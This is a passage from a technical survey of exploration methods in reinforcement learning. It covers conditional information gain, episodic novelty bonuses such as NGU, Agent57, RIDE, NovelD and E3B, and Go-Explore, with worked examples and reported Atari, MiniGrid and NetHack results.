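LPM had the smallest drop, but it started well below ensemble disagreement, and with noise present its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the variation between its own runs. The drops also reflect more than attraction to noise, because an agent that chose the freezing action at random would stand still about half the time even if it got no reward from the noise. The poor result for aleatoric subtraction still conflicts with the much better result Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported in their own tests.

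On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND in the same study. This suggests that rewarding learning progress can also help in environments without a noisy TV.

### Conditional information gain

Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined sequence separately. If the ensemble disagrees about one corridor junction, a plan that stays there for 15 steps earns the full bonus 15 times, although the later visits would teach the agent little. Conditional information gain (CIG), the method of Joseph and colleagues, subtracts what earlier steps in the same plan already cover:

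bonus = log(disagreement + noise − overlap with earlier steps)

The noise term is the ensemble's average squared error on past data. The overlap depends on whether the models disagree in the same way at both steps. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1, and the noise term is 0.1. The reward for the first step is log(1 + 0.1), or about 0.10. If the models disagree in an unrelated way at the second step, its reward is also about 0.10. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the overlap is 1/1.1 = 0.91, and the reward for the second step falls to log(1.1 − 0.91), or about −1.66.

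Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other bonuses on 12 tasks, five of which had action-triggered noise. All the agents received no extrinsic reward and used the same world model, with an ensemble of five networks if the bonus required an ensemble. In the noisy MiniGrid tasks, only CIG and Plan2Explore kept solving the puzzles at a meaningful rate, and CIG solved more. In a noise-free chain of seven rooms, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. CIG had an estimated chance of more than 79% of beating any given competitor on a randomly chosen task.

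In one noise-free maze, however, a bonus for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes as CIG, but this advantage disappeared with noise. When the researchers removed parts of CIG in the robot maze, they found that the overlap term sped up learning, but they could not isolate any benefit from the noise term. CIG's resistance to noise therefore seems to come mainly from the ensemble it shares with Plan2Explore. The computation needed for the overlaps grows with the cube of the plan's length. It is negligible for 15 steps but may be too much for an episode of several hundred.

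### The alarm environment

These experiments do not show whether a bonus would lead to good exploration if the agent maximized it perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett, studies this question with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes, inspection and play. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits that respond to buttons and colors that change at random. The agent already knows the rules of the display and can hear the alarm in either mode.

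By one criterion, a policy explores at least as well as another if a fixed procedure, which may use random numbers, can turn the first policy's data into data like the second would have collected. The procedure must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. Its error must approach zero as the agent collects more data.

Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected can fake the records of one that played by copying the alarm signals and generating the display with coin flips. An agent that played cannot do the reverse, because the alarm may still ring later no matter how long it has been silent. That agent can only guess the answer, and in at least one possible world it will be wrong at least half the time.

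Several common rewards favor play anyway:

- Pseudo-counts reward rare observations. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros. Over 64 steps it earns a total bonus of about 15, compared with about 23 for an agent that keeps the display busy. Over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips inspection.
- Surprise is the same for both modes at startup, two bits. The display then adds one bit each time it changes color, so surprise favors play at every discount factor below 1.
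- Empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, favors play because the digits respond to the buttons.

Information gain favors inspection at every discount factor below 1. So do two simpler measures of how far the agent's beliefs move, but both fail in another example. An agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain totals four bits in the first case and three in the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the agent gets 1.875 for learning all four bits at once, but 1 for each of the three smaller steps, or 3 in total. The agent gets more reward for learning less because this measure gives a higher total when the same evidence is split into several updates.

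Even information gain can fail without discounting. An agent that only listens for the alarm eventually gains as much information on average as one that inspects, two bits in total, because a future alarm becomes less likely as the silence continues. The two policies therefore score the same, even though only the inspecting agent learns the answer at startup.

Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain rewards every improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability. If the least likely world has a probability of 0.1, an average error of 0.01 means that the error in any one world is at most 0.1. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so the average error can be small even when the error in some world is large. The guarantee extends to certain infinite sets of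 worlds, but not to the alarm's.

They also construct a score directly from the errors in reconstructing other policies' records. It rewards every improvement for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. A simplified version did better than a belief-based reward in 18 of 22 small planning problems, tied in two and lost in two, but an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

All these results concern policies that maximise a reward exactly. They don't cover how well an agent explores while it is learning. An agent trained over many episodes on the same machine might try both modes before it settles on play. Its training data would then include the result of an inspection, even though its final policy never inspects.

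## Novelty within an episode, and worlds that never repeat

Most of the bonuses described so far measure lifelong novelty by comparing an observation with everything the agent has seen since training began. The bonus for a repeated observation therefore fades permanently. After visiting a room in 10,000 games, an agent gets almost no bonus for returning, even if the room has a door it has never opened.

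Episodic novelty compares an observation only with what the agent has seen in the current episode. Even after thousands of games, the first visit to a room in a new game earns the full bonus, and a second visit in the same game earns much less. The agent therefore maximizes its bonus by visiting as many different places as possible in each game, including familiar places that lead to unfamiliar ones. Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune used this kind of bonus in 2018 and called it "intra-life" exploration, but their method needed privileged information about the game.

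### Novelty as distance in steps

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) call an observation novel if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from every observation in its memory of the current episode. They train a network to predict whether two observations are near each other. Pairs that the agent saw within k steps of each other are positive examples, and pairs much further apart are negative ones. The network's output is close to 1 for observations it predicts are near each other and close to 0 otherwise.

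At each step, the program compares the current observation with every one in memory and takes the 90th percentile of the results, C. It uses a percentile instead of the maximum because a single wrong comparison could otherwise make a new place look familiar. The bonus is α(β − C). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a C of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.4, and a C of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.4. The program stores an observation only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. If it stored every observation, the current one would always be one step from the last one stored, and the agent would never earn a bonus. The program empties the memory before each new episode.

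This definition partly protects against the noisy-TV problem. A random channel is hard to predict, but it is only one button press away from the previous picture, so it does not count as novel.

Savinov and colleagues compared their method with ICM in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes whose layout and textures change in every episode. The ICM agent learned to fire its weapon until it ran out of ammunition, because it could not predict the next frame. In the version where the agent always started far from the goal, it earned 10 points each time it reached the goal. PPO averaged 8.6 points, PPO with ICM 11.2, and PPO with episodic curiosity 24.7. Episodic curiosity averaged 40.5 when its distance network kept training alongside the policy. An agent that received a bonus for each new grid cell, based on its true coordinates, averaged 54.3, so the learned distance measure could still be improved.

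### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined episodic and lifelong novelty in an agent known as NGU. It turns each observation into a list of features f(x) with an inverse model like ICM's. These features go into a memory that starts empty in every episode. The episodic bonus is

r_episodic = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of the current features in memory, and c = 0.001. The similarity K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε) depends on the squared distance d² to the neighbour, divided by a running average d_m² of such distances. With ε = 0.001, K is 1 for an identical entry and about 0.001 for one at the average distance.

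Suppose the program uses ten neighbours. If all ten are at the average distance, the sum is 0.01 and the bonus is about 9.9. If one of the ten is identical to the current observation, the bonus drops to about 1, and if four are identical, it drops to about 0.5. The sum therefore acts as a count of visits within the episode, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is that count.

The agent multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong factor based on the RND error. The factor is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its running average, clipped to between 1 and 5. An error three standard deviations above average gives a factor of 4. An error below average gives a factor of 1, so lifelong familiarity can remove the extra reward but cannot reduce the episodic bonus.

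Because this bonus never disappears, an agent trained on it would keep exploring even when it should be collecting points. Badia and colleagues therefore train a family of 32 policies, each with its own reward r_e + βr_i. The weight β ranges from 0, for a policy trained only on points, to 0.3. One network takes β as an input and estimates the action values for all 32 policies, so what it learns from exploring can help the policy with β = 0, which is the one used for evaluation. That policy uses a discount factor of 0.997, and the most exploratory one uses 0.99.

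In a test without extrinsic rewards, a single exploratory policy had to find its way through a new maze in each episode while the walls changed colour randomly at every step. It learned to follow each branch to the end and then backtrack. Agents with RND, or with random features instead of inverse-model features, mostly moved back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made every frame look new.

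On Atari, NGU averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where RND had found no positive reward. It crossed 14 rooms before its first reward and visited 46 rooms in an average game. It also averaged about 100,000 points in Private Eye, well above the average human score. But on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 10,400, the same as its base agent, R2D2, with an ordinary RND bonus. R2D2 is a relative of DQN that has a recurrent memory and learns from many copies of the game at once.

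The lifelong factor helped in some games and probably hurt in others. With a single policy, removing it lowered the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000. The average on Pitfall! rose from 9,400 to 15,200, although the runs varied widely. Badia and colleagues suggest that the on-screen timer in Pitfall! may be one reason, because it makes RND treat familiar rooms as new.

### All 57 Atari games

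NGU beat the average human in 51 of the 57 standard Atari games, but failed badly in a few that simpler agents played well. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) traced part of these failures to the shared network. They placed an agent and a coin at random in an empty room and ended the episode when the agent took the coin. The agent should go straight to the coin to score, but avoid it and visit every other cell to collect bonuses. As the bonus weight increased, NGU's network had difficulty representing both sets of values, and its scoring policy got worse.

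Agent57 uses two separate networks instead of RND's two value heads, and adds their outputs as Q = Q_e + βQ_i. This fixed the coin task and raised the score in Surround, a game with a similar conflict, from random to nearly optimal.

NGU also divided its playing time equally among its policies. Agent57 instead runs a separate bandit algorithm for each copy of the game. At the start of each episode, the bandit chooses one of 32 pairs of bonus weight and discount factor, and its reward is the game score. It uses a variant of the upper-confidence-bound rule based on only the last 160 episodes, because the policies keep changing, and it picks a pair at random half the time.

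The discount factors now go up to 0.9999. This matters in Skiing, where the agent receives the result of a run only at the end. A reward 3,000 steps away keeps 74% of its weight at 0.9999 but only about 0.01% at 0.997. A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 made R2D2 unstable across the full set of games, so it was important to choose the discount factor separately for each game.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the average human in all 57 games. It passed that mark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, for Skiing, where the difficulty is mainly in connecting early actions to a late reward. Not all of the improvement came from novelty. With the bandit and a choice of discount factors but no intrinsic reward, R2D2 beat the average human in 54 games, up from 52.

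Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reduced the cost to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, with an agent called MEME. They started from Agent57 and changed mostly how it learns:

- Agent57 computes its learning targets from an older copy of its network, which is stable but slow. MEME uses the current network and skips updates that would push an estimate further away from the older copy once it is already far off.
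- MEME trains all the policies in the family on each piece of experience, instead of only the policy that collected it.
- It keeps more of each recorded sequence when it estimates returns, so news of a rare reward reaches earlier steps faster.
- A separate output learns to imitate the policy implied by the action values, which smooths out sudden changes.

The first of these changes made the largest difference when the researchers removed them one at a time. On average, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames per game than Agent57, and the factor ranged from 9 in Road Runner to 721 in Skiing. This fits the earlier evidence that poor exploration was not the only reason DQN failed. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye were still among the last games in which MEME passed the human score. Kapturowski and colleagues report similar results with sticky actions, but they trained a new agent for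 every game.

### New levels in every episode

In Atari games, the rooms are the same in every episode. A procedurally generated environment builds a new level each time, so an agent cannot succeed by learning one map. MiniGrid, for example, has tasks in which the agent sees only part of the grid and must find its way through a chain of rooms, fetch a key, or move a ball that blocks a locked door.

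Lifelong counts can fail here in two opposite ways. If the count depends on exact details such as the layout or the colour of a door, every state in a new level has a count of zero, so every step earns the same bonus. If novelty is estimated by a neural network that generalises across levels, the network may soon treat all corridors and doors as familiar, so every step earns almost no bonus. In both cases, the bonus does not help the agent choose where to go in the current level.

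Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) trained agents without extrinsic reward in a chain of ten rooms. When the maze was the same in every episode, agents with lifelong counts or RND reached the ninth room, and agents with ICM reached the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, agents with counts reached only the fourth room, those with RND the third, and those with ICM the second. Agents trained with RIDE, the method the paper introduced, reached the last room in both cases.

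Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games that OpenAI introduced in 2019, also generates its levels. Agents usually train on a limited number of levels and then play new ones, so Procgen mainly tests generalisation. Yiding Jiang, Zico Kolter and Roberta Raileanu argued in 2023 that exploration also helps generalisation, because an agent that explores its training levels more widely is better prepared for unfamiliar situations in new ones. They improved test scores with a method that explores where epistemic uncertainty is high.

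### Three bonuses on one path

RIDE rewards the agent for changing its surroundings. It uses ICM's features φ, but measures how much they change from one state s to the next state s′, instead of how badly a model predicts them:

RIDE bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

N_ep(s′) is the number of visits to s′ in the current episode. Without this division, the agent could earn the same reward forever by going back and forth through a door.

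Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, reward the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. They published a later version as NovelD:

NovelD bonus = max(w(s′) − αw(s), 0) on the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 afterwards

Here w is the RND error, which measures lifelong novelty, and α is a constant, equal to 1 in the original version. If w is 0 in known territory and 1 everywhere else, an agent that enters an unexplored corridor earns a total of 1, whether the corridor is 10 or 100 cells long. An ordinary novelty bonus would total 10 in the shorter corridor and 100 in the longer one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes an agent spend too long on the longest corridors and neglect the others.

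E3B, from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) by Mikael Henaff, Roberta Raileanu, Minqi Jiang and Tim Rocktäschel, measures how unusual the features are for the current episode:

E3B bonus = φ(s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s′), where C = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over all earlier observations in the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The features come from an inverse model. C describes an ellipse around the features seen so far, and the bonus is large for features that fall outside it. If each state has its own feature, the bonus reduces to a count, as other elliptical bonuses do, and equals 1/(n + λ) after n visits.

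Suppose an agent starts in corridor cell A, steps to cell B, enters room R, goes back to B and enters R again. Let φ be (1, 0) for both corridor cells, which look much alike, and (0, 1) for the room. The RND errors are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for R, and α and λ are both 1.

| Step | RIDE | NovelD | E3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B to R | 1.41 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| R to B | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
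| B to R again | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the agent first enters the room, the features change by √2, or about 1.41, and RIDE divides this change by 1. When the agent returns to B, RIDE divides the same change by √2, which gives a bonus of 1. Before first entering the room, the agent has seen the feature (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) never, so E3B gives a bonus of 1/(0 + 1) = 1 for entering. All three methods give their largest bonus for entering the room, but RIDE still gives a sizable bonus for going back and forth, while NovelD gives none. The absolute sizes matter less because each method multiplies its bonus by its own weight.

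The methods also differ late in training. If RND's prediction error has become equally low in corridors and rooms, NovelD gives no bonus anywhere on this path, while RIDE and E3B give the same bonuses as before if their features have not changed. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider a lasting bonus an advantage because it keeps rewarding exploration, but Zhang and colleagues object that the final policy may pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. NGU avoids this conflict by training a separate policy with a bonus weight of zero.

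In MiniGrid, Zhang and colleagues reported that their method solved all 12 of the hardest tasks within 120 million steps, while RIDE and the other methods they tested scored zero on half of them. One of those methods, AMIGo, is known to do better with 500 million steps, so its result reflects the limited training time.

### What the episodic count should include

RIDE and NovelD both check whether the agent has already visited a state in the current episode. In MiniGrid, a program can do this by counting exact observations in a table. The E3B paper found that the success of RIDE, NovelD and similar methods depended critically on these counts.

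Exact counts stop working when irrelevant details keep changing. If the walls in the example changed colour at every step, each return to B would look like a first visit. RIDE would then give a reward of 1.41 for every trip through the doorway, and NovelD's first-visit rule would no longer prevent repeated rewards.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has this problem. It generates a new dungeon for every game, and its screen can include a counter that increases with each turn, so no two screens are the same. A designer can choose to count only the agent's positions, or only the text messages the game displays. Counting positions works well if the agent has to find a staircase, but poorly if it has to pick up and use an object without moving far. Tang and colleagues' hand-made codes for Montezuma's Revenge had the same difficulty, but here it arises within a single episode. E3B avoids the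 choice by using features from the inverse model, and it achieved the best results at the time on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of smaller environments built from NetHack.

These results are far from mastery of NetHack. Death is permanent, and to win the full game a player must descend through dozens of levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back out. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported large improvements over earlier bonuses on several NetHack tasks, but the tasks covered only parts of the game. In a 2021 competition on the full game, hand-written programs clearly outscored neural agents, and no entry came close to winning. Much of the later work has used rewards from language models, so these older results do not establish how far an agent built in 2026 could get.

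### When lifelong novelty still helps

Mikael Henaff, Minqi Jiang and Roberta Raileanu compared lifelong and episodic novelty bonuses in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023). In a contextual MDP, a context chosen at the start of each episode determines the level. Lifelong bonuses worked better when the optimal value of a state varied little between contexts, and episodic bonuses worked better when it varied a lot.

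For example, suppose only the wall colours change between episodes and the goal is always in the east wing. An agent that has searched the west wing in earlier episodes has no reason to search it again. A lifelong bonus that ignores colour sends the agent east, while an episodic bonus rewards it for searching the west wing in every episode. If the goal moves to a random place in each episode, the west wing is worth searching again, but the lifelong bonus discourages the agent from searching it. Combining the two bonuses was more robust than using either alone when the researchers varied how much the levels had in common. Designers often don't know the degree of overlap in advance, which is a practical argument for combinations such as NGU and NovelD.

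### Exploration needs memory

An episodic bonus can lead an agent to useful information, but the agent must also remember it. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested E3B and NovelD with five kinds of recurrent network and one network without memory. They ran each combination ten times on three tasks.

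In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. E3B raised the success rate of RetNet, a network with a form of linear attention, from 16% to 56%. The rate rose only from 14% to 18% for the older GRU network, and fell from 6% to zero for the agent without memory.

In a second task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and remember it until it reached a fork. The GRU scored 50% without a bonus, no better than chance, and 92% with E3B. This time the agent had to remember only one fact, which even a simpler network could do once the bonus had led it to look. In the third task, every agent saw the same kind of sequence on a fixed schedule and had to repeat it backwards. Exploration could not reveal anything extra, and the bonuses had almost no effect.

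The researchers then changed the rewards in MysteryPath. The table gives RetNet's success rates.

| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Also for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| Also a small penalty for each wrong step | 0% | 55% | 57% |

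Rewarding the agent for progress taught the network what to remember, and E3B's exploration bonus then hindered learning. Rewarding the agent for re-entering known tiles also gave it frequent feedback, but that feedback didn't help it learn the path, and the agent still needed the bonus. How often a task gives rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs an exploration bonus.

With the penalty, every agent without a bonus learned to stay on safe tiles until time ran out, although following the path would still have earned the most. NovelD prevented this even though its bonus per step was 0.3 times the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty to get the agent moving again. They tested small tasks with discrete actions and a single learning algorithm, so the result may not hold for larger environments.

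## Go-Explore and the idea of returning before exploring

A novelty bonus has to reward the agent for finding a new place and also bring it back there in later episodes so that it can go further. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, uses an archive of the places it has reached instead of a bonus. It returns to one of these places and only then starts acting at random.

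### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue in *Go-Explore* that agents with exploration bonuses often fail to return to promising places, for two reasons. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two long corridors. It explores the first half of the west corridor, and the bonus there fades. A few random steps then take it into the east corridor, where everything is new, and it explores that corridor to the end.

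The far half of the west corridor still offers a full bonus, but the way there offers almost none. The agent's network has probably also forgotten the route, because it has since trained on data from the east. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment, meaning that the agent has lost track of a promising frontier. They doubt that letting the bonus slowly grow back would help, because the agent could then repeat the process indefinitely.

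Some methods are less prone to detachment than others. R-MAX would not detach, because it uses its model to plan a new route to the frontier. An episodic bonus should also help, since it rewards the agent for walking through the first half of the corridor again in every episode.

The second problem, derailment, occurs when the agent's own exploratory actions stop it from returning to the frontier. Suppose the frontier lies 200 steps along a narrow ledge where any wrong step is fatal. If randomness causes a wrong step 5% of the time, the agent reaches the frontier with probability 0.95^200, or about once in 28,500 episodes. If the rate is 0.1%, the agent gets there in 82% of episodes but hardly explores at all. It needs little randomness on the way and a lot at the frontier, whereas ε-greedy and entropy terms encourage randomness equally everywhere.

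Both explanations are hypotheses. The researchers later found some evidence of derailment in a robot task, but they did not measure how often agents with bonuses detach.

### How the search works

Go-Explore first reduces each Atari frame to a tiny grey image. In the 2019 version, this image had 11 × 8 pixels and eight levels of brightness. All frames with the same tiny image belong to one cell. The archive initially contains only the starting cell, and the program then repeats four steps:

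1. It chooses a cell from the archive at random, giving more weight to promising cells.
2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, with the emulator state, the score and the sequence of actions that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

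Repeating actions makes the explorer run or climb in one direction for about 20 steps on average. This phase uses no neural network.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) gives each cell a weight of 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. A cell with a C of 3 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a C of 99 has a weight of 0.1, so the program is five times as likely to choose the first. The formula resembles a count-based bonus, but it only determines where the next round starts, and no policy has to learn from it.

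The combination lock shows how much returning can help. An agent that flips a coin at each of the lock's 20 choices opens it about once in a million episodes. If the agent still guesses at random but can restart from a saved position, chosen uniformly from all those it has reached, it needs only about 107 attempts on average, because it doesn't have to repeat its earlier correct guesses.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes this phase as "essentially a biased random tree search". Ecoffet and colleagues trace the archive back at least to Kearns and Singh's E3, which also kept track of known states and explored beyond them. E3 treated every state separately, which is impossible with Atari screens, so Go-Explore has to group them into cells.

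### Cells that are too large or too small

If a cell covers too many situations, the program treats a new place as already visited and never saves it, while cells that are too small fill the archive with almost identical frames. Ecoffet and colleagues ran into both problems in Pitfall! in 2019. With the cells they had tuned for Montezuma's Revenge, the search reached about 22 rooms, almost stopped finding new cells after 500 million frames, and never found a reward. With 16 levels of brightness instead of eight, it reached up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

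Pitfall! also has rooms that look alike but are in different parts of the map. Cells based only on the current image merge these rooms at any resolution.

One solution is to define cells using knowledge of the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote code that extracted the explorer's position, room, level and keys held from the screen, and they used this information to define the cells. The search then finished the first level after 58 million frames on average. With image cells, it took 640 million, and only 57% of runs finished the level.

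Recording the keys also helps with the two locked doors at the end of the first level, where RND agents usually failed. An explorer that has spent its keys and one that has saved them are in different cells even if they stand in the same place, so a route that earns points by opening an easy door cannot replace one that can still finish the level.

For the *Nature* paper, the researchers automated the choice of image size and brightness levels. At regular intervals, the program tries different settings on a sample of recent frames and rates each one by

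H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. With a target of 1,000, a setting that produces 1,000 equally full cells scores 1. One that produces 4,000 equally full cells scores 0.5, and one that produces 1,000 cells with an H of 0.6 scores 0.6. With image cells chosen this way, Go-Explore finally scored in Pitfall!, and the resulting agents averaged 6,954 points, slightly more than the average human.

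### Turning a route into a policy

The search produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. Sticky actions would make the list fail, just as they made the Brute's memorised routes fail. A second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, therefore trains a neural network to play well despite random disturbances.

Go-Explore uses the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen introduced in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The algorithm needs one recorded game and starts training near the end of that game. In their example, the agent starts in front of a key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once it succeeds often enough, the program moves the starting point back to halfway up the ladder, and later to the point where the agent has to jump over a skull. Each time, the agent only has to learn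 a short new stretch before it reaches a point from which it can already score.

Salimans and Chen used a human demonstration, whereas Go-Explore generates its own. The agent trains with PPO to match or beat the demonstration's score. Because it doesn't have to copy the demonstration's actions, it can skip detours and sometimes does much better.

In 2019, training from a single demonstration that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge succeeded in only 40% of attempts. When the researchers gave the algorithm ten demonstrations from different searches, all five attempts succeeded. Training from demonstrations also used more frames than the exploration phase, averaging 4.35 billion.

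In Pitfall!, the search with game-specific cells found routes worth about 70,000 points, but training on the full routes failed, so the researchers had to cut them to about half their length. They suspect training failed because the network could not tell similar-looking rooms apart.

### Results from 2018 to 2021

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced the first results in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They tested their agents with a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start of each game, and added results with sticky actions in December. All later tests used both the delay and sticky actions. The table gives the trained networks' average scores. In the first four rows, the networks received only the screen as input, even when the search had used game-specific cells. The network in the last row also received its target cell.

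| Version | Randomness in the test | Montezuma's Revenge, image cells | Montezuma's Revenge, game-specific cells | Pitfall!, game-specific cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, November 2018 | Start delay | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Update, December 2018 | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| Preprint, 2019 | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| *Nature* paper, loading saved states | Both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
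| *Nature* paper, returning by policy | Both | Not tested | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Even the lowest score for Montezuma's Revenge is almost three times the best earlier result with sticky actions, which was 11,618. But the very high scores are a poor measure of exploration, because the levels are nearly identical from the third on. An agent that can finish the third level can keep collecting points until it makes a mistake or runs out of time. Without the usual time limit, one agent from 2019 finished 1,441 levels and scored 18 million points, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million.

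The search also exploited a bug in which a certain sequence of actions keeps the explorer in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 2019, 57 searches with image cells finished the first level, and the best route in 51 of them used the bug. The researchers removed such routes before training.

In the *Nature* paper, Ecoffet and colleagues used image cells to train agents for 11 games that were known to be hard to explore or in which earlier agents had not beaten the average human. With sticky actions, the agents beat the average human in all 11. The search alone found routes that scored above the human average in all 55 games they tried, but they did not train policies for the other 44 because existing algorithms already played those games well.

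Agent57 passed the human average across Atari at about the same time without loading saved states, but its tests did not use sticky actions. Go-Explore scored higher in seven of the 11 games, but in Pitfall! Agent57 averaged 18,756 points, compared with 6,954 for Go-Explore with image cells.

### A robot and four shelves

The same researchers tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object reached the target shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus found none in two billion, although it counted visits to the same cells Go-Explore used.

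Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames. The second phase then produced reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs. The researchers had defined the cells by hand, using the gripper's position, whether it was touching or holding the object, and the state of the doors.

They also looked for derailment in 20 of the runs with a count-based bonus. In all 20, the arm touched the object and grasped it with both fingers at least once. But in 18 of them, grasps were at most a tenth as frequent as touches, even though grasping earned some of the largest bonuses. The agent had found the grasping states but could not reliably return to them.

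This is consistent with derailment, but also with an agent learning too slowly from a rare reward, as DQN did with the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison also does not separate the advantage Go-Explore got from its archive from the advantage it got from loading saved states, because the agents with the bonus could not load them.

### Does loading a saved game count?

Many readers objected to the announcement that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. One objection was that the start delay allowed only 31 different starting points, and Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions as a stricter test a year earlier. A more basic objection was that a learning algorithm should have to handle randomness during training too. RND had done so, and its agents had to play their way back to every room, whereas Go-Explore had explored a game without randomness and could jump straight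 to any place it had saved.

Without saved states, the search with image cells would have had to replay each route from the start. Ecoffet and colleagues calculated that finishing the first level would then have taken 33 billion frames instead of 640 million. The larger figure is about 17 times as much play as most of the RND experiments used. Replaying routes also works only if the game has no randomness.

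Lehman and colleagues replied in December 2018 that there are two kinds of problem. In the first, only the finished agent has to handle randomness. Engineers often train robots in simulators, for example, and can make a simulator deterministic and save its state. If this produces a robot that works reliably, they saw no reason to forbid it. In the second, such as learning directly in the real world, the algorithm has to handle randomness from the start. They suggested a benchmark for each kind and acknowledged that RND still held the record for the second.

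The reply justifies using the method in simulators, but the scores still do not show that Go-Explore explores better than RND under the same conditions. Exploring in a deterministic environment can also find the wrong solution. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. If the traffic is the same every time, the search will eventually find a lucky path between the cars. This path is shorter than the detour over a bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. The second phase then has to train a policy for a crossing that no policy can make safely in real traffic.

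### Returning without saved states

The *Nature* paper addresses part of the objection with a version that never loads a saved state and trains with sticky actions throughout. It uses a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes both the screen and a target as input. To return to a cell, the agent follows the recorded route one cell at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each target it reaches and 3 for the last. It may skip ahead by up to nine cells, so it can still succeed after a small deviation from the route.

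If the agent takes longer than the recorded route did to reach the next cell, the program gradually makes its actions more random until it gets there. This keeps randomness low while the agent can follow the route, which helps prevent derailment. Once the agent has returned, it either acts at random or uses the same policy to head for another cell, usually one from the archive but sometimes a neighbouring cell that hasn't been archived yet. By the end of training, the agent had discovered about four times as many cells by exploring with the policy as by acting at random.

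This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, so Go-Explore does not need saved states or a deterministic game to score well. It should also avoid the highway problem, because the agent has to make the crossing again each time it returns. But the researchers tested it only on these two games and only with game-specific cells. It is therefore unclear whether it would work with image cells, and its scores cannot be fairly compared with those of RND or Agent57, which had no game-specific help. Yijie Guo and colleagues independently developed a similar method, DTSIL, in 2019, but tested it without sticky actions.

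Later work has tried to replace Go-Explore's hand-designed parts. In 2022, Quentin Gallouédec and Emmanuel Dellandréa proposed a version that uses a learned representation instead of cells. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) notes that Go-Explore has no general rule for choosing where to return, and uses a learned world model to find goals from which further exploration looks most promising. Intelligent Go-Explore, from 2024, uses a language model to make such choices.

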